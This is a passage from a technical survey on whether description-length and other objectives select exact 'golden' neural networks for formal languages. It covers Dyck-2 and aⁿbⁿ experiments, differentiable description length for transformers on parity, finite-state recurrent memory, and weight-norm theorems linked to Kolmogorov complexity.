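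On Dyck-2, the architecture search found a 327-bit network, which is 252 bits shorter than the golden network. It needs 8.75 more bits to encode the training data, so its total is 243 bits lower. Its test loss is 2.0% higher. The training strings contain 577 bracket pairs, and a perfect counter that guessed the kind of each closing bracket would need one extra bit per pair, or 577 bits in all. Since the smaller network needs only 8.75 extra bits, it must keep track of nearly all the kinds in the training strings. The published results do not show whether it does so with a full stack or with something that fails at greater depth.

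More data should eventually favour the golden network, because the cost of its code is fixed while its advantage on the data grows. Suppose that the gap in fit grows in proportion to the data. With k times as many strings, the two totals are equal when

579 + 2,121.53·k = 327 + 2,130.28·k

which gives k = 252/8.75 = 28.8. The golden network would need about 29 times the data, or 14,400 strings, to win. The weight search found a 490-bit version with the same fit to the training data and no measurable test gap. For that version the difference in code length is only 163 bits, so about 19 times the data would be enough, or 9,300 strings.

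The assumption of proportional growth probably overstates how many strings the golden network needs to win. The search selected the 327-bit network partly for its fit to these 500 strings, on which it loses 0.0175 bits per string. On the test set it loses about 0.046 bits per string, even without the strings of more than ten brackets. At that rate, the original golden network would win at about 5,400 strings and the 490-bit version at about 3,500.

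The calculation is too optimistic in another respect, because it compares the golden network with only one other network. With 14,400 strings, a search might find a 400-bit network that fits better than the 327-bit one and still beats the golden network. The calculation gives the number of strings at which the golden network overtakes the 327-bit one, but it may need many more to become the minimum. The 2022 experiment by Lan and colleagues is a rough check. With 20,000 strings, the hand-built stack beat the best evolved network, but those strings took about 7.4 bits each to encode, compared with 4.2 here, and the search did not start from the stack.

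The toy English result has a different cause. The 414-bit network is 456 bits shorter than the golden one and also encodes the training data in 0.8 fewer bits, so repeating the same sample would never reverse the ranking, but a different sample could. The network's test gap is about 0.09 bits, and each zero probability adds about 33 bits because the score replaces it with 10⁻¹⁰, so the strings the network gives zero probability can have a combined probability of at most about 0.3%. A sample of 500 contains one or two such strings on average, and perhaps one sample in four contains none. If the training score used true zeros, a single such string would make the network's data code infinitely long, and the golden network would score better. With the replacement, reversing the ranking would take about 14 of them, which means a sample of roughly 5,000.

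The weight search on toy English also ended at a worse network than it started from, with a test gap of 0.8%. This network takes 318 fewer bits to encode than the golden network, but the data takes 4.85 more. By the calculation used for Dyck-2, the golden network would need about 66 times as much data to score better. Using the test gap instead gives 18 times, or 8,900 strings.

Three of the twelve description-length runs therefore clearly fail the study's own standard. In each case, the other objectives led to networks much further from the optimum. The comparison favours description length, but on samples of this size, minimizing it does not reliably preserve a correct network whose code is long.

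### Failures on long strings

Mistakes on long strings barely change a test loss weighted by probability. The aⁿbⁿ test set includes strings with n above 1,000, but all strings with n of at least 50 have a combined probability of 0.7⁴⁹, or about 3 in 100 million. If a network gave every symbol in those strings a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, its test gap would grow by 0.003%, which rounds to 0.0 in the tables. The LSTM that Lan and colleagues trained miscounts from n = 73 onward, but those errors alone would not prevent a reported gap of 0.0%.

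The daggers are more informative than the percentages, because a network gets one for any zero, however rare the string is. The L1 architecture search on aⁿbⁿ produced a network with a gap of only 0.2%, but that network has a dagger. A network that was perfect except for one zero on every string with n above 24 would also have a gap of 0.2%. So a gap that looks like a small error in frequency may come from a network that stops working just beyond the training lengths.

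The daggers also miss some failures. If the counter in the golden aⁿbⁿ network reached zero too early, the probability of b would become exactly 0, and the network would be marked with a dagger. If the counter reached zero too late, the network would get no dagger, because the end marker's probability would be wrong, at about 3 in 10 million, but not zero. Reporting the first length at which each network fails, as the LSTM study did for its best trained network, would have revealed both errors.

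### One penalty strength and one sample

Abudy and colleagues did not report how their results change with λ. They list λ = 1 for gradient descent and no value for the genetic searches, but the Dyck-1 results imply an upper limit for the latter. The L1 architecture search replaced the golden network with one that saves 56.3 bits on the data but has an L1 sum 18.6 higher. This improves the score only if λ is at most about 3 bits per unit of weight, whereas the description-length code uses 7 bits for a weight of 1, and more for the connection that carries it. The penalties were therefore fairly light in the genetic searches and probably far too heavy in gradient descent. Neither experiment tested intermediate values, at which an L1 penalty might discourage memorization and still leave a counter or a stack intact.

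All the runs also used a single random seed and one training sample per language. This matters little for the finding that cross-entropy does not favour the golden network, since refitting a probability would produce a network that scores better than the golden one in nearly every sample. The successes of description length depend more on chance. On aⁿbⁿ, the search apparently replaced the true stopping probability of 0.3 with 2/7. In the aⁿbⁿcⁿ sample, the observed frequency was 0.295, and the search kept 0.3. Another draw could have reversed these outcomes, and another toy English sample could have included a sentence that the 414-bit network rules out.

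## Transformers computing parity under a differentiable description length

When each weight is written as a fraction, the description length changes in jumps and gradient descent can't minimize it, so the studies so far minimized it by mutating small networks. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) constructed a description length that gradient descent can minimize and applied it to transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. They tested it on parity, which a two-state machine can compute, by comparing a hand-compiled network with networks trained from random weights.

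### Why parity is hard for a transformer

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A recurrent network can solve it with one bit of memory that flips at every 1. A transformer processes all positions at once in a fixed number of layers, without passing a state along the string. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of values from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately.

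Parity is harder than majority to compute from an average. With equal attention weights, a string of n symbols with k ones gives the average k/n. To decide whether the ones are in the majority, the network only has to compare k/n with ½. For parity, the answer changes every time k/n moves by 1/n, so the feed-forward network has to compute a function that switches n times, and longer strings need more switches.

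Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, analyse the difficulty of computing parity in terms of sensitivity, the number of positions at which changing one symbol changes the answer. Parity has sensitivity n on every string of length n. They prove that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, so one layer cannot compute parity. They also construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity using ordinary softmax attention and position codes that do not depend on the length of the string.

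Deeper transformers can therefore express the solution, but it is hard to find. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with uniformly random weights almost surely fails at parity once the strings are long enough. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work which found that the loss oscillates strongly around some of the key weights. Other architectures have less trouble. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a model with local updates, trained on strings of 16 symbols, was correct on strings of up to a million.

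### A code within a constant of the best

On small samples, the choice of code can reverse the ranking of two networks. Shaw and colleagues looked for codes whose details matter less as the data grow. They started from Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function f on a fixed universal machine. Any other universal machine can run that program after reading an interpreter for the first machine, so changing the machine changes K(f) by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever f is.

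The same reasoning applies to two-part codes for networks. Such a code has a prior α, which assigns a probability to every setting h of the weights. Sending labels Y to a receiver who already has the inputs X then takes

−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h) bits.

Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code universal if its shortest total code length on any dataset is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. Up to a constant, a universal code's shortest total length is the minimum of K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X, f) over all computable functions f.

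A transformer of fixed size cannot meet this standard, because it has a limited number of layers and positions. Asymptotic optimality is therefore defined for a family of codes, one for each limit on time and memory. The family is asymptotically optimal if every member comes within the same constant of the lowest total that programs within its limits can reach. As the limits grow, this lowest total approaches the universal minimum.

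### A Turing machine in transformer weights

To prove that such a family exists, Shaw and colleagues compiled a universal Turing machine into transformer weights with ALTA, a compiler for symbolic programs. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. In the transformer, each position holds one cell of the tape, and each layer performs one step of the machine. Attention fetches the symbol under the head and determines for each position whether the head is next to it. The feed-forward network then looks up the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.

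All layers have the same weights, so a longer computation needs more layers but no more weights. The program z is a row of extra "prompt" tokens before the input, each storing one bit as 1 or −1. The other weights act as the interpreter, and their number does not depend on the program or the limits.

The prior assigns probability 2^(−|z|) to the weights compiled from a program z of |z| bits, and zero to all other weights. The description length of a function is then the length of its shortest program within the limits, as the definition requires. This proves little beyond the existence of such a prior, and gradient descent could not use it because it assigns zero probability to nearly every network that training would pass through.

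### What the constant leaves open

The additive constant does not depend on the data, so it becomes negligible once the dataset is large and complex enough, but on a small dataset it can decide the result. A constant of a few hundred bits could reverse many of the rankings that Abudy and colleagues found, and the theorem does not bound its size.

The guarantee also covers only the minimum of the objective. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and a universal code has to give only one of them a short description. Shaw and colleagues point out that such a code may poorly rank networks trained with a different objective.

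Even the shortest description that fits the data may be wrong elsewhere. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, start from a standard bound. If a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n independent examples, and that rule takes ℓ bits, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(ℓ·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

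For 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.7%. It does not cover examples from another source, such as longer strings. One of their examples is a nested calculation in which an inner result stays visible and equals the final answer throughout training. If copying that result is a shorter rule than doing the calculation, a description-length learner will copy it and fail when the two numbers differ.

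### A distribution over each weight

For the differentiable version, Shaw and colleagues replaced the single value of each weight with a distribution β, usually a bell curve with a trainable mean and width. The prior α is trainable too. The cost of a weight is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

KL(β ‖ α) = the average, over values w drawn from β, of log₂ β(w) − log₂ α(w)

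The objective adds up this cost over all the weights and then adds the average cross-entropy of networks with weights drawn from β.

The divergence counts as a description length because of the "bits back" argument, which Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp made in 1993. The sender draws w at random from β and encodes it with the prior, which takes −log₂ α(w) bits. After decoding everything, the receiver can work out β and recover the −log₂ β(w) random bits used to draw w. The net description length is the difference between these two quantities. A weight that must be precise needs a narrow β and therefore many bits, while a weight that does not affect the output can have β equal to α and adds no bits.

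A group of weights shares one prior, a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of several bell curves. The prior's density is smooth, so gradient descent can move the weights and its peaks together.

### Why repeated values are cheap

Suppose that the sign of a weight has to carry one bit. If the prior is a single bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a β whose mean is z of its own standard deviations from zero needs at least ½·log₂(1 + z²) bits. A sign that is right 99.9% of the time requires z = 3.1, which takes at least 1.7 bits. Reducing the errors to one in a million raises this minimum to 2.3 bits. If the prior instead has two narrow peaks of equal weight, at −1 and 1, and β coincides with one of them, β's density there is twice the prior's. The sign then takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit, with practically no errors.

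More generally, suppose that N weights take only a few distinct values, and that a fraction pᵢ of them has the i-th value. The best prior has a narrow peak of weight pᵢ at each value. A weight with that value costs −log₂ pᵢ bits, and the whole group costs

N·H(p) = −N·Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ.

For example, if 990 of 1,000 weights are 0, five are 1 and five are −1, the group takes 91 bits under the mixture prior. The fraction code takes 7 bits for each of these weights, or 7,000 in all. Unused weights therefore add almost nothing to the description length under the mixture prior, even in a fixed architecture.

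The size of a value does not matter either, since 127 takes no more bits than 1 if it is equally common. The sender also has to transmit the positions of the peaks, but Shaw and colleagues use the same number of bits for any position, whether it is 0.02234 or 1. Unlike the fraction code, which favours simple numbers, this objective favours using few distinct numbers.

Shaw and colleagues prove that the mixture version is also asymptotically optimal. Each program bit is stored at one of the prior's peaks, −1 or 1, and adds one bit to the description length. Unused prompt tokens add nothing, and the interpreter adds a constant. The proof requires a prior with more than one peak. An L2 penalty corresponds to a single bell curve around zero, under which each program bit adds more than one bit, though *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects weight norms to program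 length in a different way.

### The parity experiment

The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 symbols, and the test strings had 21 to 40. For the compiled network, Shaw and colleagues used a program that moves through the string from right to left, one position per layer, and flips a bit at every 1. The program needs at least as many layers as the string has symbols, so the transformers had 42 layers. It does not emulate a Turing machine or use the prompt tokens.

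Maximum likelihood in the table means training on cross-entropy alone. SGD is a simpler form of gradient descent than Adam.

| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of weights (bits) | Training labels (bits) | Accuracy on 21–40 symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Maximum likelihood | – | 25 | 56.4 |
| Random | Description length, Adam | 2,810,000 | 236 | 60.4 |
| Random | Description length, SGD | 2,440,000 | 158,000 | 49.6 |
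| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100 |

The compiled network's total is about 3,000 times lower than that of the network trained with Adam, although both classified every training string correctly. The search failed to find a network that scores better on the objective, as also happened with the hand-built stack for Dyck-2. The balance between the two parts of the objective does not explain the failure, because Shaw and colleagues multiplied the divergence by 0.001, which is close to the share of the training set in each batch of 128 strings.

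A network that ignores its input would also have had a shorter description length than the trained ones. If every weight is zero and the prior has one narrow peak there, the weights add no bits. The network gives both answers a probability of ½, so the labels take 100,000 bits, one twenty-eighth of the total reached with Adam. The trained networks are so far from the minimum that they are weak evidence about what the objective selects. The four-point difference between 60.4% and 56.4% is no reason to credit the objective with better generalization.

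Much of the description length comes from the starting values. Each β began with a standard deviation of about 0.007, because training did not converge with larger ones, while the bell curves of the prior began at about 1.15. At those values each weight takes about 6.7 bits to encode, so the 131,072 weights in the feed-forward matrices of a single layer take about 880,000 bits. To reduce this, training has to widen the distributions without ruining the predictions, or gather the weights into clusters.

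It is an open question whether some network scores below 870 bits but fails on long strings. Shaw and colleagues treat the compiled network's score only as an upper bound on the minimum. A lower-scoring network that fails is perhaps less likely here than for the LSTM counter, where a leaking gate had a shorter code and caused errors only on long strings. The parity program repeats the same step in every layer, so a weight that matters for a string of 30 symbols also matters for a string of three.

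The compiled network is not golden in the strict sense, since 42 layers are too few for strings much longer than 40 symbols. Adding layers would let it handle longer strings, without increasing the description length if all layers share their weights.

### A prior with one peak

To find out why training failed, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 16 hidden units on a much easier task, copying four binary inputs to four outputs. A hand-made solution needs only the values 0, 20 and −10. Training that started from this solution ended with a total of 98.7 bits and perfect accuracy. By the formula above, the original weights would take 128 bits to encode, so training probably shortened the solution's description without making it less accurate.

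When training started from random weights, the best of five divergence strengths gave a total of 337 bits, including 224 for the weights. The resulting network also copied every input correctly. At the highest strength, the weights took only 3 bits, but accuracy fell to 54%.

The prior of the hand-made solution has separate, narrow peaks. In training from random weights, the prior's three bell curves merged into one broad peak, which Shaw and colleagues name as a possible cause of the failure. This may happen because random weights start out spread broadly around zero, and a single wide peak fits them well. Under such a prior, clustering the weights does not shorten the description, so the clusters that would justify separate peaks never form.

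### Earlier trainable substitutes

Variational codes of this kind had a poor record before 2025. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* found that variational codes compressed data surprisingly poorly, even though they are meant to minimize the description length. Shaw and colleagues suggest this was because the priors had weak guarantees and optimization was difficult. Bayes by Backprop, a 2015 method for training variational codes by gradient descent, also uses a mixture as its prior. But both of its bell curves have a mean of zero, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, so the prior has only one peak and cannot reward clusters at other values.

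Incremental codes did much better in the same experiments. The sender transmits the labels in blocks and encodes each block with a network trained on the earlier ones. The receiver can repeat the training, so the sender never transmits any weights. This code is longer than one that encodes all the labels with the final network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proved that the extra length bounds the description length of the trained weights when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. On two image datasets, the extra length had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalization error. The paper uses the extra length to measure a training run, not as a loss for gradient descent to minimize.

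A cruder substitute is the L0 norm, the number of nonzero weights. Torres and Futrell (2023), in *Simpler neural networks prefer subregular languages*, trained small LSTMs with a differentiable relaxation of it. They multiplied each weight by a random mask between 0 and 1, with a trainable probability of being exactly 0. The penalty is λ times the expected number of masks above 0. They interpret the resulting objective as a two-part code, but the L0 norm counts every nonzero weight equally, however many digits it has.

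A finite-state machine can recognize each of the languages tested. Some are also subregular, which here means that their only rules forbid certain sequences of symbols. In three matched sets, with the same number of nonzero weights, the LSTMs reached a lower error on the subregular languages than on the others.

Torres and Futrell also trained LSTMs on words that satisfied two rules. One forbids the substring ac, and the other, a form of parity, bans a letter after an odd number of a's. The networks preferred the substring rule, most strongly when they had about 25 to 75 nonzero weights. Under the heaviest penalties, they gave every symbol the same probability. In *L0-regularization induces subregular biases in LSTMs*, Torres and Futrell found that the preference grew and then disappeared in the same way in 225 networks.

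The two rules need finite-state machines of equal size, but the LSTMs favoured one of them. So two rules can be equally simple in one description language but not in another, because description lengths in the two languages can differ by an additive constant. The training words fitted both rules, so neither counted as the correct one, and the experiment did not test length generalization.

### Gradient descent on puzzles and algorithms

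No one appears to have published a run in which a transformer trained from random weights reached a parity solution with a description as short as the compiled one's. Gradient descent on a description length has worked better on visual puzzles. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) trained a randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters on one puzzle at a time, without its solution. This method solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that resembles an IQ test. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it replaced a search through programs with a loss borrowed from variational autoencoders, plus a penalty on the decoder. The puzzles test whether a network can infer a rule from very few examples, but not whether it applies the rule correctly to inputs of every length.

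In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) succeeded on algorithmic tasks by changing the architecture and the training data instead of adding a description-length term. Their small recurrent controllers read and write symbols on an unlimited grid and learn from traces of an expert program. A trace lists what the program read, what it wrote and where it moved at each step, but not its internal state. After training on 25 traces of binary addition with numbers of up to three digits, a controller added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested.

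The loss was the squared error between the controller's outputs and the expert's actions. The basic controller's outputs are linear and can match those actions exactly, so a perfect controller has a loss of zero, as in El-Naggar's experiments with a clipped output. In a version with softmax probabilities, Papazov and colleagues kept only the most probable transition in each case. They proved that the resulting discrete machines correctly add and multiply binary numbers of any length.

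## Regular languages, where gradient training can reach exact recognition

Papazov and colleagues rounded their softmax controllers to obtain exact machines. On a regular language, an ordinary recurrent network can do this rounding itself at every step. A language is regular if a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can recognize it. Parity is regular, and so is Dyck-2 with limited nesting depth.

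Every recurrent network on a real computer has finite memory. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes that a network with D units of k bits each is equivalent to a machine with 2^(kD) states. In practice, tasks differ in how many states the network must keep apart. For aⁿbⁿ the number grows with n, while parity needs only two states at any length. Two states can be far enough apart for the network to correct small errors.

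### A memory cell with room for error

Take the strings of a's, b's and c's in which the last letter other than c is an a. A network has to remember one bit, which a sets, b resets and c leaves alone. One tanh unit is enough:

h_t = tanh(w·h_{t−1} + x_t)

Let w be 2, and let the input x be 3 for a, −3 for b and 0 for c. The state starts at −0.958, and the network accepts if the final state is positive.

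During a run of c's, the state approaches 0.958 or −0.958, the two nonzero solutions of h = tanh(2h). Both are attractors, so nearby states move towards them. If a disturbance lowers the state from 0.958 to 0.858, the next three c's bring it to 0.937, 0.954 and 0.957.

The network also classifies every string correctly if w is anywhere between 1.7 and 2.1, the input for c is between −0.3 and 0.3, the input for a is at least 3, and the input for b is at most −3. After an a, the state is at least tanh(3 − 2.1) = 0.72, whatever it was before. If the state is at least 0.7 when a c arrives, the next state is at least tanh(1.7 · 0.7 − 0.3) = 0.71. So after an a, the state stays above 0.7 through any number of c's, and by symmetry it stays below −0.7 after a b.

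*On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) gives general conditions, including w > 1, under which a tanh unit works as such a switch. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) proves that a tanh cell has only one stable state if w is between 0 and 1, which explains the condition on w. For example, with w = 0.9 and an input of −0.01 for c, the state drifts to −0.097 from either side, and the cell loses the bit. Larger machines work on the same principle. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) proves that a network that multiplies states by inputs can simulate any machine with n states using n + 1 sigmoid units of limited precision.

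The ReLU counter has no comparable region, because it is exact only if its recurrent weight is 1 and its two steps cancel. An error of 0.05% in that weight made it fail on 32 nested brackets, whereas the memory cell tolerates a 5% increase in w at any length. A tanh unit also could not count without limit by storing each count as an attractor, because correction needs a gap between neighbouring states and only a finite number of gaps of a given size fit between −1 and 1.

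### How training finds a finite machine for parity

Such a region can exist without training reaching it. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units on streaming parity, where the network must report the parity after each symbol. They used plain gradient descent on all strings of up to 10 symbols, with squared error as the loss and no regularizer. The error also went to zero on much longer strings, up to the longest they tested, 10,000 symbols.

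To see how this came about, they extracted a finite-state machine from the network after each pass over the data. They treated two strings as reaching the same state if the distance between their hidden vectors was less than 1% of the vectors' standard deviation. At first, different strings reached different states, forming a tree that memorized the data. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to an existing state. The error then fell at all string lengths at once.

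For parity, a finite machine that fits the data is right at every length if each of its states can be reached by a string of at most nine symbols. The training set then contains every transition and the correct output after it. Since the correct output depends only on the previous output and the new symbol, any chain of these transitions gives correct outputs. This argument treats merged vectors as identical, but they were only close, so the network must also keep the remaining differences from growing. The test on 10,000 symbols suggests that it does.

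Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by continuity. If two strings require the same outputs from now on and the network is right about only one of them, moving the other's hidden vector towards it lowers the loss. All 103,460 pairs that merged did require the same later outputs. In a simplified model of two nearby vectors, such a pair merges if

C < N·G^(n−m)

Here N is the number of continuations of the two strings in the training data, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter string. The untrained network shrinks distances by a factor G < 1 at each step, and C is a constant. More data and smaller initial weights therefore make mergers more likely.

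The experiments showed a sharp boundary of this kind. With enough data and small enough initial weights, accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50% to 100%. Networks on both sides of the boundary had fitted the training set, so the training loss did little to favour the finite machine over the memorizing tree. The amount of data and the size of the initial weights determined which one training reached. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour with tanh units and on random machines with up to seven states, but they write that networks generalize to all lengths only "sometimes".

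### How often training succeeds

Earlier results with cross-entropy looked more uniform. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs with 256 units trained on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and scored 100% on strings of 41 to 500 symbols in four regular tasks, including parity. Each score was the best of 30 runs, with ten seeds at each of three learning rates. On parity, the hidden states of a simple recurrent network formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current parity and the last symbol.

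Butoi and colleagues reported averages as well as maxima. Their networks had five layers and about 64,000 parameters, and the simple recurrent networks used tanh. They trained the networks on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on 5,010 strings of up to 500. The basic loss was the cross-entropy of a single accept-or-reject decision at the end of the string. Some runs added a loss for predicting which symbols may come next, a loss for the probability of the next symbol, or both.

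The table gives their results for parity, with validation strings no longer than the training strings. Each row covers ten runs with randomly drawn learning rates and batch sizes. The last column is an estimate from the mean and spread, assuming that each run either solved the task or guessed.

| Network | Added loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Best run (%) | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
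| Simple recurrent | none | 50.7 | 52.5 | 0 |
| Simple recurrent | valid symbols | 71.2 | 100 | 4 |
| Simple recurrent | probabilities | 60.5 | 100 | 2 |
| Simple recurrent | both | 70.6 | 100 | 4 |
| LSTM | none | 66.4 | 100 | 3 |
| LSTM | valid symbols | 90.2 | 100 | 8 |
| LSTM | probabilities | 59.9 | 100 | 2 |
| LSTM | both | 61.3 | 100 | 2 |

By this estimate, about 25 of the 80 runs succeeded. The failures on parity seem to come mainly from the search. Butoi and colleagues also repeated all eight setups with validation strings of up to 80 symbols. In 13 of the resulting 16 setups, the run with the lowest validation loss scored 100% on both the training strings and the long test strings. In the other three, even that run got only about 55% of the training strings right. Among these selected runs, then, the ones that reached a low loss had also learned the rule.

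That was not true of every regular language. Even Pairs contains the binary strings whose first and last symbols match. One LSTM scored 100% on the training strings and on validation strings of up to 80 symbols, with a validation loss of 0.000, but only 76.1% on strings of up to 500 symbols. One possible cause is that an LSTM can store the first symbol using a forget gate slightly below 1, so that the stored value decays over time as a count would, instead of holding it in a stable state (an attractor).

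On Dyck-2 with a maximum depth of three, the best simple recurrent network reached 99.9%. On Cycle Navigation, where the network must decide whether a list of moves around a five-position cycle ends with the correct final position, no network exceeded 93.4%. The networks struggled to reject strings with the right format but the wrong final digit, and neither larger models nor more data solved the problem.

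### When wider margins help

Training moved the ReLU counter away from its exact weights because the objective rewarded wider margins. The memory cell can widen its margins without leaving the exact region. The table shows the effect of increasing all its weights by the same factor. The last column gives the range of inputs for c that the cell can tolerate at every step.

| w | Inputs for a and b | Stored states | Small error left after one step | Tolerated input for c |
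|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±3 | ±0.958 | 17% | ±0.53 |
| 3 | ±4.5 | ±0.995 | 3% | ±1.30 |
| 4 | ±6 | ±0.999 | 0.5% | ±2.15 |

Larger weights bring the stored states closer to 1 and −1. If the readout accepts when the state is positive, this moves every output closer to its label, so cross-entropy falls. The cell also gets better at correcting errors. As the weights go to infinity, tanh becomes a step function and the cell becomes a discrete machine, which Merrill calls a saturated network.

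The cross-entropy loss keeps falling along this path, so no finite weights minimize it, and an exact recognizer is never its optimum. This does no harm here because every network on the path accepts the same strings. A mild L2 penalty would produce a finite optimum that can still lie in the region where recognition is exact, but a strong one could pull w below 1 and erase the memory.

Noise during training can also favour saturation. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added a little noise to the activation function, and the units tended to saturate to compensate for it. The hidden states formed clusters, and when the researchers disturbed a state at random, it returned to its cluster.

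Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, disagrees that the push towards wider margins helps. The task is binary addition with one pair of bits per step, starting from the lowest, so the network has to remember only the carry. Anselmi trained a network of two tanh units on the 256 sums of two four-bit numbers, simplified its weights by hand, and proved that the simplified network adds numbers of any length. A single weighted sum of the two units stores the carry, staying near 0 when there is no carry and near ¼ when there is one. The proof also covers an open region of weights around this solution.

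Anselmi argues that training with cross-entropy keeps changing the weights even when every answer is right, and that this destabilizes the memory. Anselmi therefore trained with a different loss, which equals cross-entropy while the probability of the right answer is below 0.90, is zero from 0.90 to 0.98, and penalizes overconfidence above 0.98.

The networks that scored 100% on long parity strings were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, so its continued push on the weights does not always destroy the memory. In the memory cell, larger weights make the stored bit more stable. Anselmi's objection is stronger as a claim about the optimizer, since a finite step can leave the exact region even if the loss favours staying inside it. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025) describes unstable training on languages of infinitely long strings. One network reached 100% validation accuracy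 and then fell to chance, and another kept swinging between the two. The paper attributes both failures to local minima, not to the loss function. Anselmi also writes that a suitably trained network "inevitably" reaches an exact solution because exact solutions fill open regions. The failed parity runs show that ordinary training can miss these solutions even when they fill an open region.

### Exact recognition and exact probabilities

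The memory cell's tolerance depends on what the network has to output. To recognize a string, the network only has to put its output on the correct side of ½. A golden network in the strict sense also has to give the true probability of each next symbol. If that probability is 0.3, almost any small change in the readout weights makes the output wrong.

While a memory cell's state is still settling, the network's probabilities can be wrong without affecting recognition. Suppose a string may end only when the cell is in its high state, and then with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the log-odds of stopping are −0.85 at a state of 0.958, which gives this probability, and rise by 2 per unit of state. Just after the symbol a switches the cell from low to high, the state is only 0.795, so the network gives a stopping probability of 0.24. Doubling the cell's weights and adjusting the readout raises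 this to 0.29, so wider margins also reduce this error.

They do not address sampling error. If strings in the regular language made of repetitions of 01 stop with probability 0.3 after each 01, refitting that probability to the sample lowers the cross-entropy but does not change which strings the network accepts, as with aⁿbⁿ.

Only one of the losses Butoi and colleagues used, the one for next-symbol probabilities, is subject to this error, and their results do not show that the error caused failures. Adding that loss lowered the LSTM's mean accuracy on parity but raised the simple recurrent network's.

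Their accuracies measure acceptance, so they are compatible with the finding that golden networks are not optima of cross-entropy. Lan and colleagues and Abudy and colleagues applied a stricter standard than acceptance, mostly to languages that need a counter or a stack. On a regular language, a network that starts from saturated golden weights and trains on next-symbol prediction should refit its probabilities and keep its memory, as long as the steps are small and any penalty is mild. A test like the one Abudy and colleagues ran on aⁿbⁿ could check this if it used a regular language and reported the first recognition error separately from the error in the probabilities.

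## Theorems in which a regularized objective selects the general solution

Penalties on weight size did badly in the experiments with golden networks, but two theoretical papers seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (also titled *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*), Musat (2026) offers an explanation of why weight decay works. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, much as an L2 penalty does. Musat argues that the smallest weight norm with which a network can compute a function reflects the length of the function's shortest program. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove that an idealized learner with a partly norm-based regularizer generalizes to longer strings on a large class of tasks, including Dyck-1 and aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

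### The smallest norm that computes a function

Musat's networks are looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly until a designated output turns positive. Each pass adds a blank position to the context, so the memory can grow without limit. Every weight comes from a fixed finite set, in which the smallest nonzero magnitude is δ. In the revision of November 2026, the theorem covers every function f from strings to strings that some program computes on all inputs. Among all looped transformers that compute f on every input, the smallest possible value of Σ|w|^p is

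(1 + o(1)) · δ^p · K(f)/log₂ K(f).

The penalty is L1 when p = 1 and L2 when p = 2. K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and o(1) is a relative error that goes to zero as K(f) grows. The theorem is therefore about rules that hold at every length, not about how well a network fits one dataset. The first version of the paper proved a looser bound for networks that output a single fixed string.

The proof that the norm cannot be smaller encodes the network as a program. A network with W nonzero weights uses at most 2W units, so naming the two units that a weight connects takes about 2·log₂(2W) bits. The weights can be listed in any order, which saves about log₂ W bits per weight. The whole network then takes about W·log₂ W bits, plus a fixed program that runs it. If W were much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f), the total would be less than K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, which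 is a contradiction.

Musat shows that the norm can be this small by building a network from the shortest program. The constructed network stores the program in the positions of its nonzero weights, because storing each bit in its own weight would take too many weights. For example, if a matrix has a single 1 in each row and column, 1,000 ones can record any of 1000! orderings, which amounts to 8,529 bits. A small circuit of ReLU units copies the stored matrix to the end of the context, reading one entry per pass. A fixed Turing machine, built into the other weights, then decodes the program and runs it on the input. The weights that store the program all have magnitude δ, and the remaining weights become negligible as the program gets longer.

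The theorem needs fixed precision to stop small weights from hiding information in their digits.

### Short rules and fixed languages

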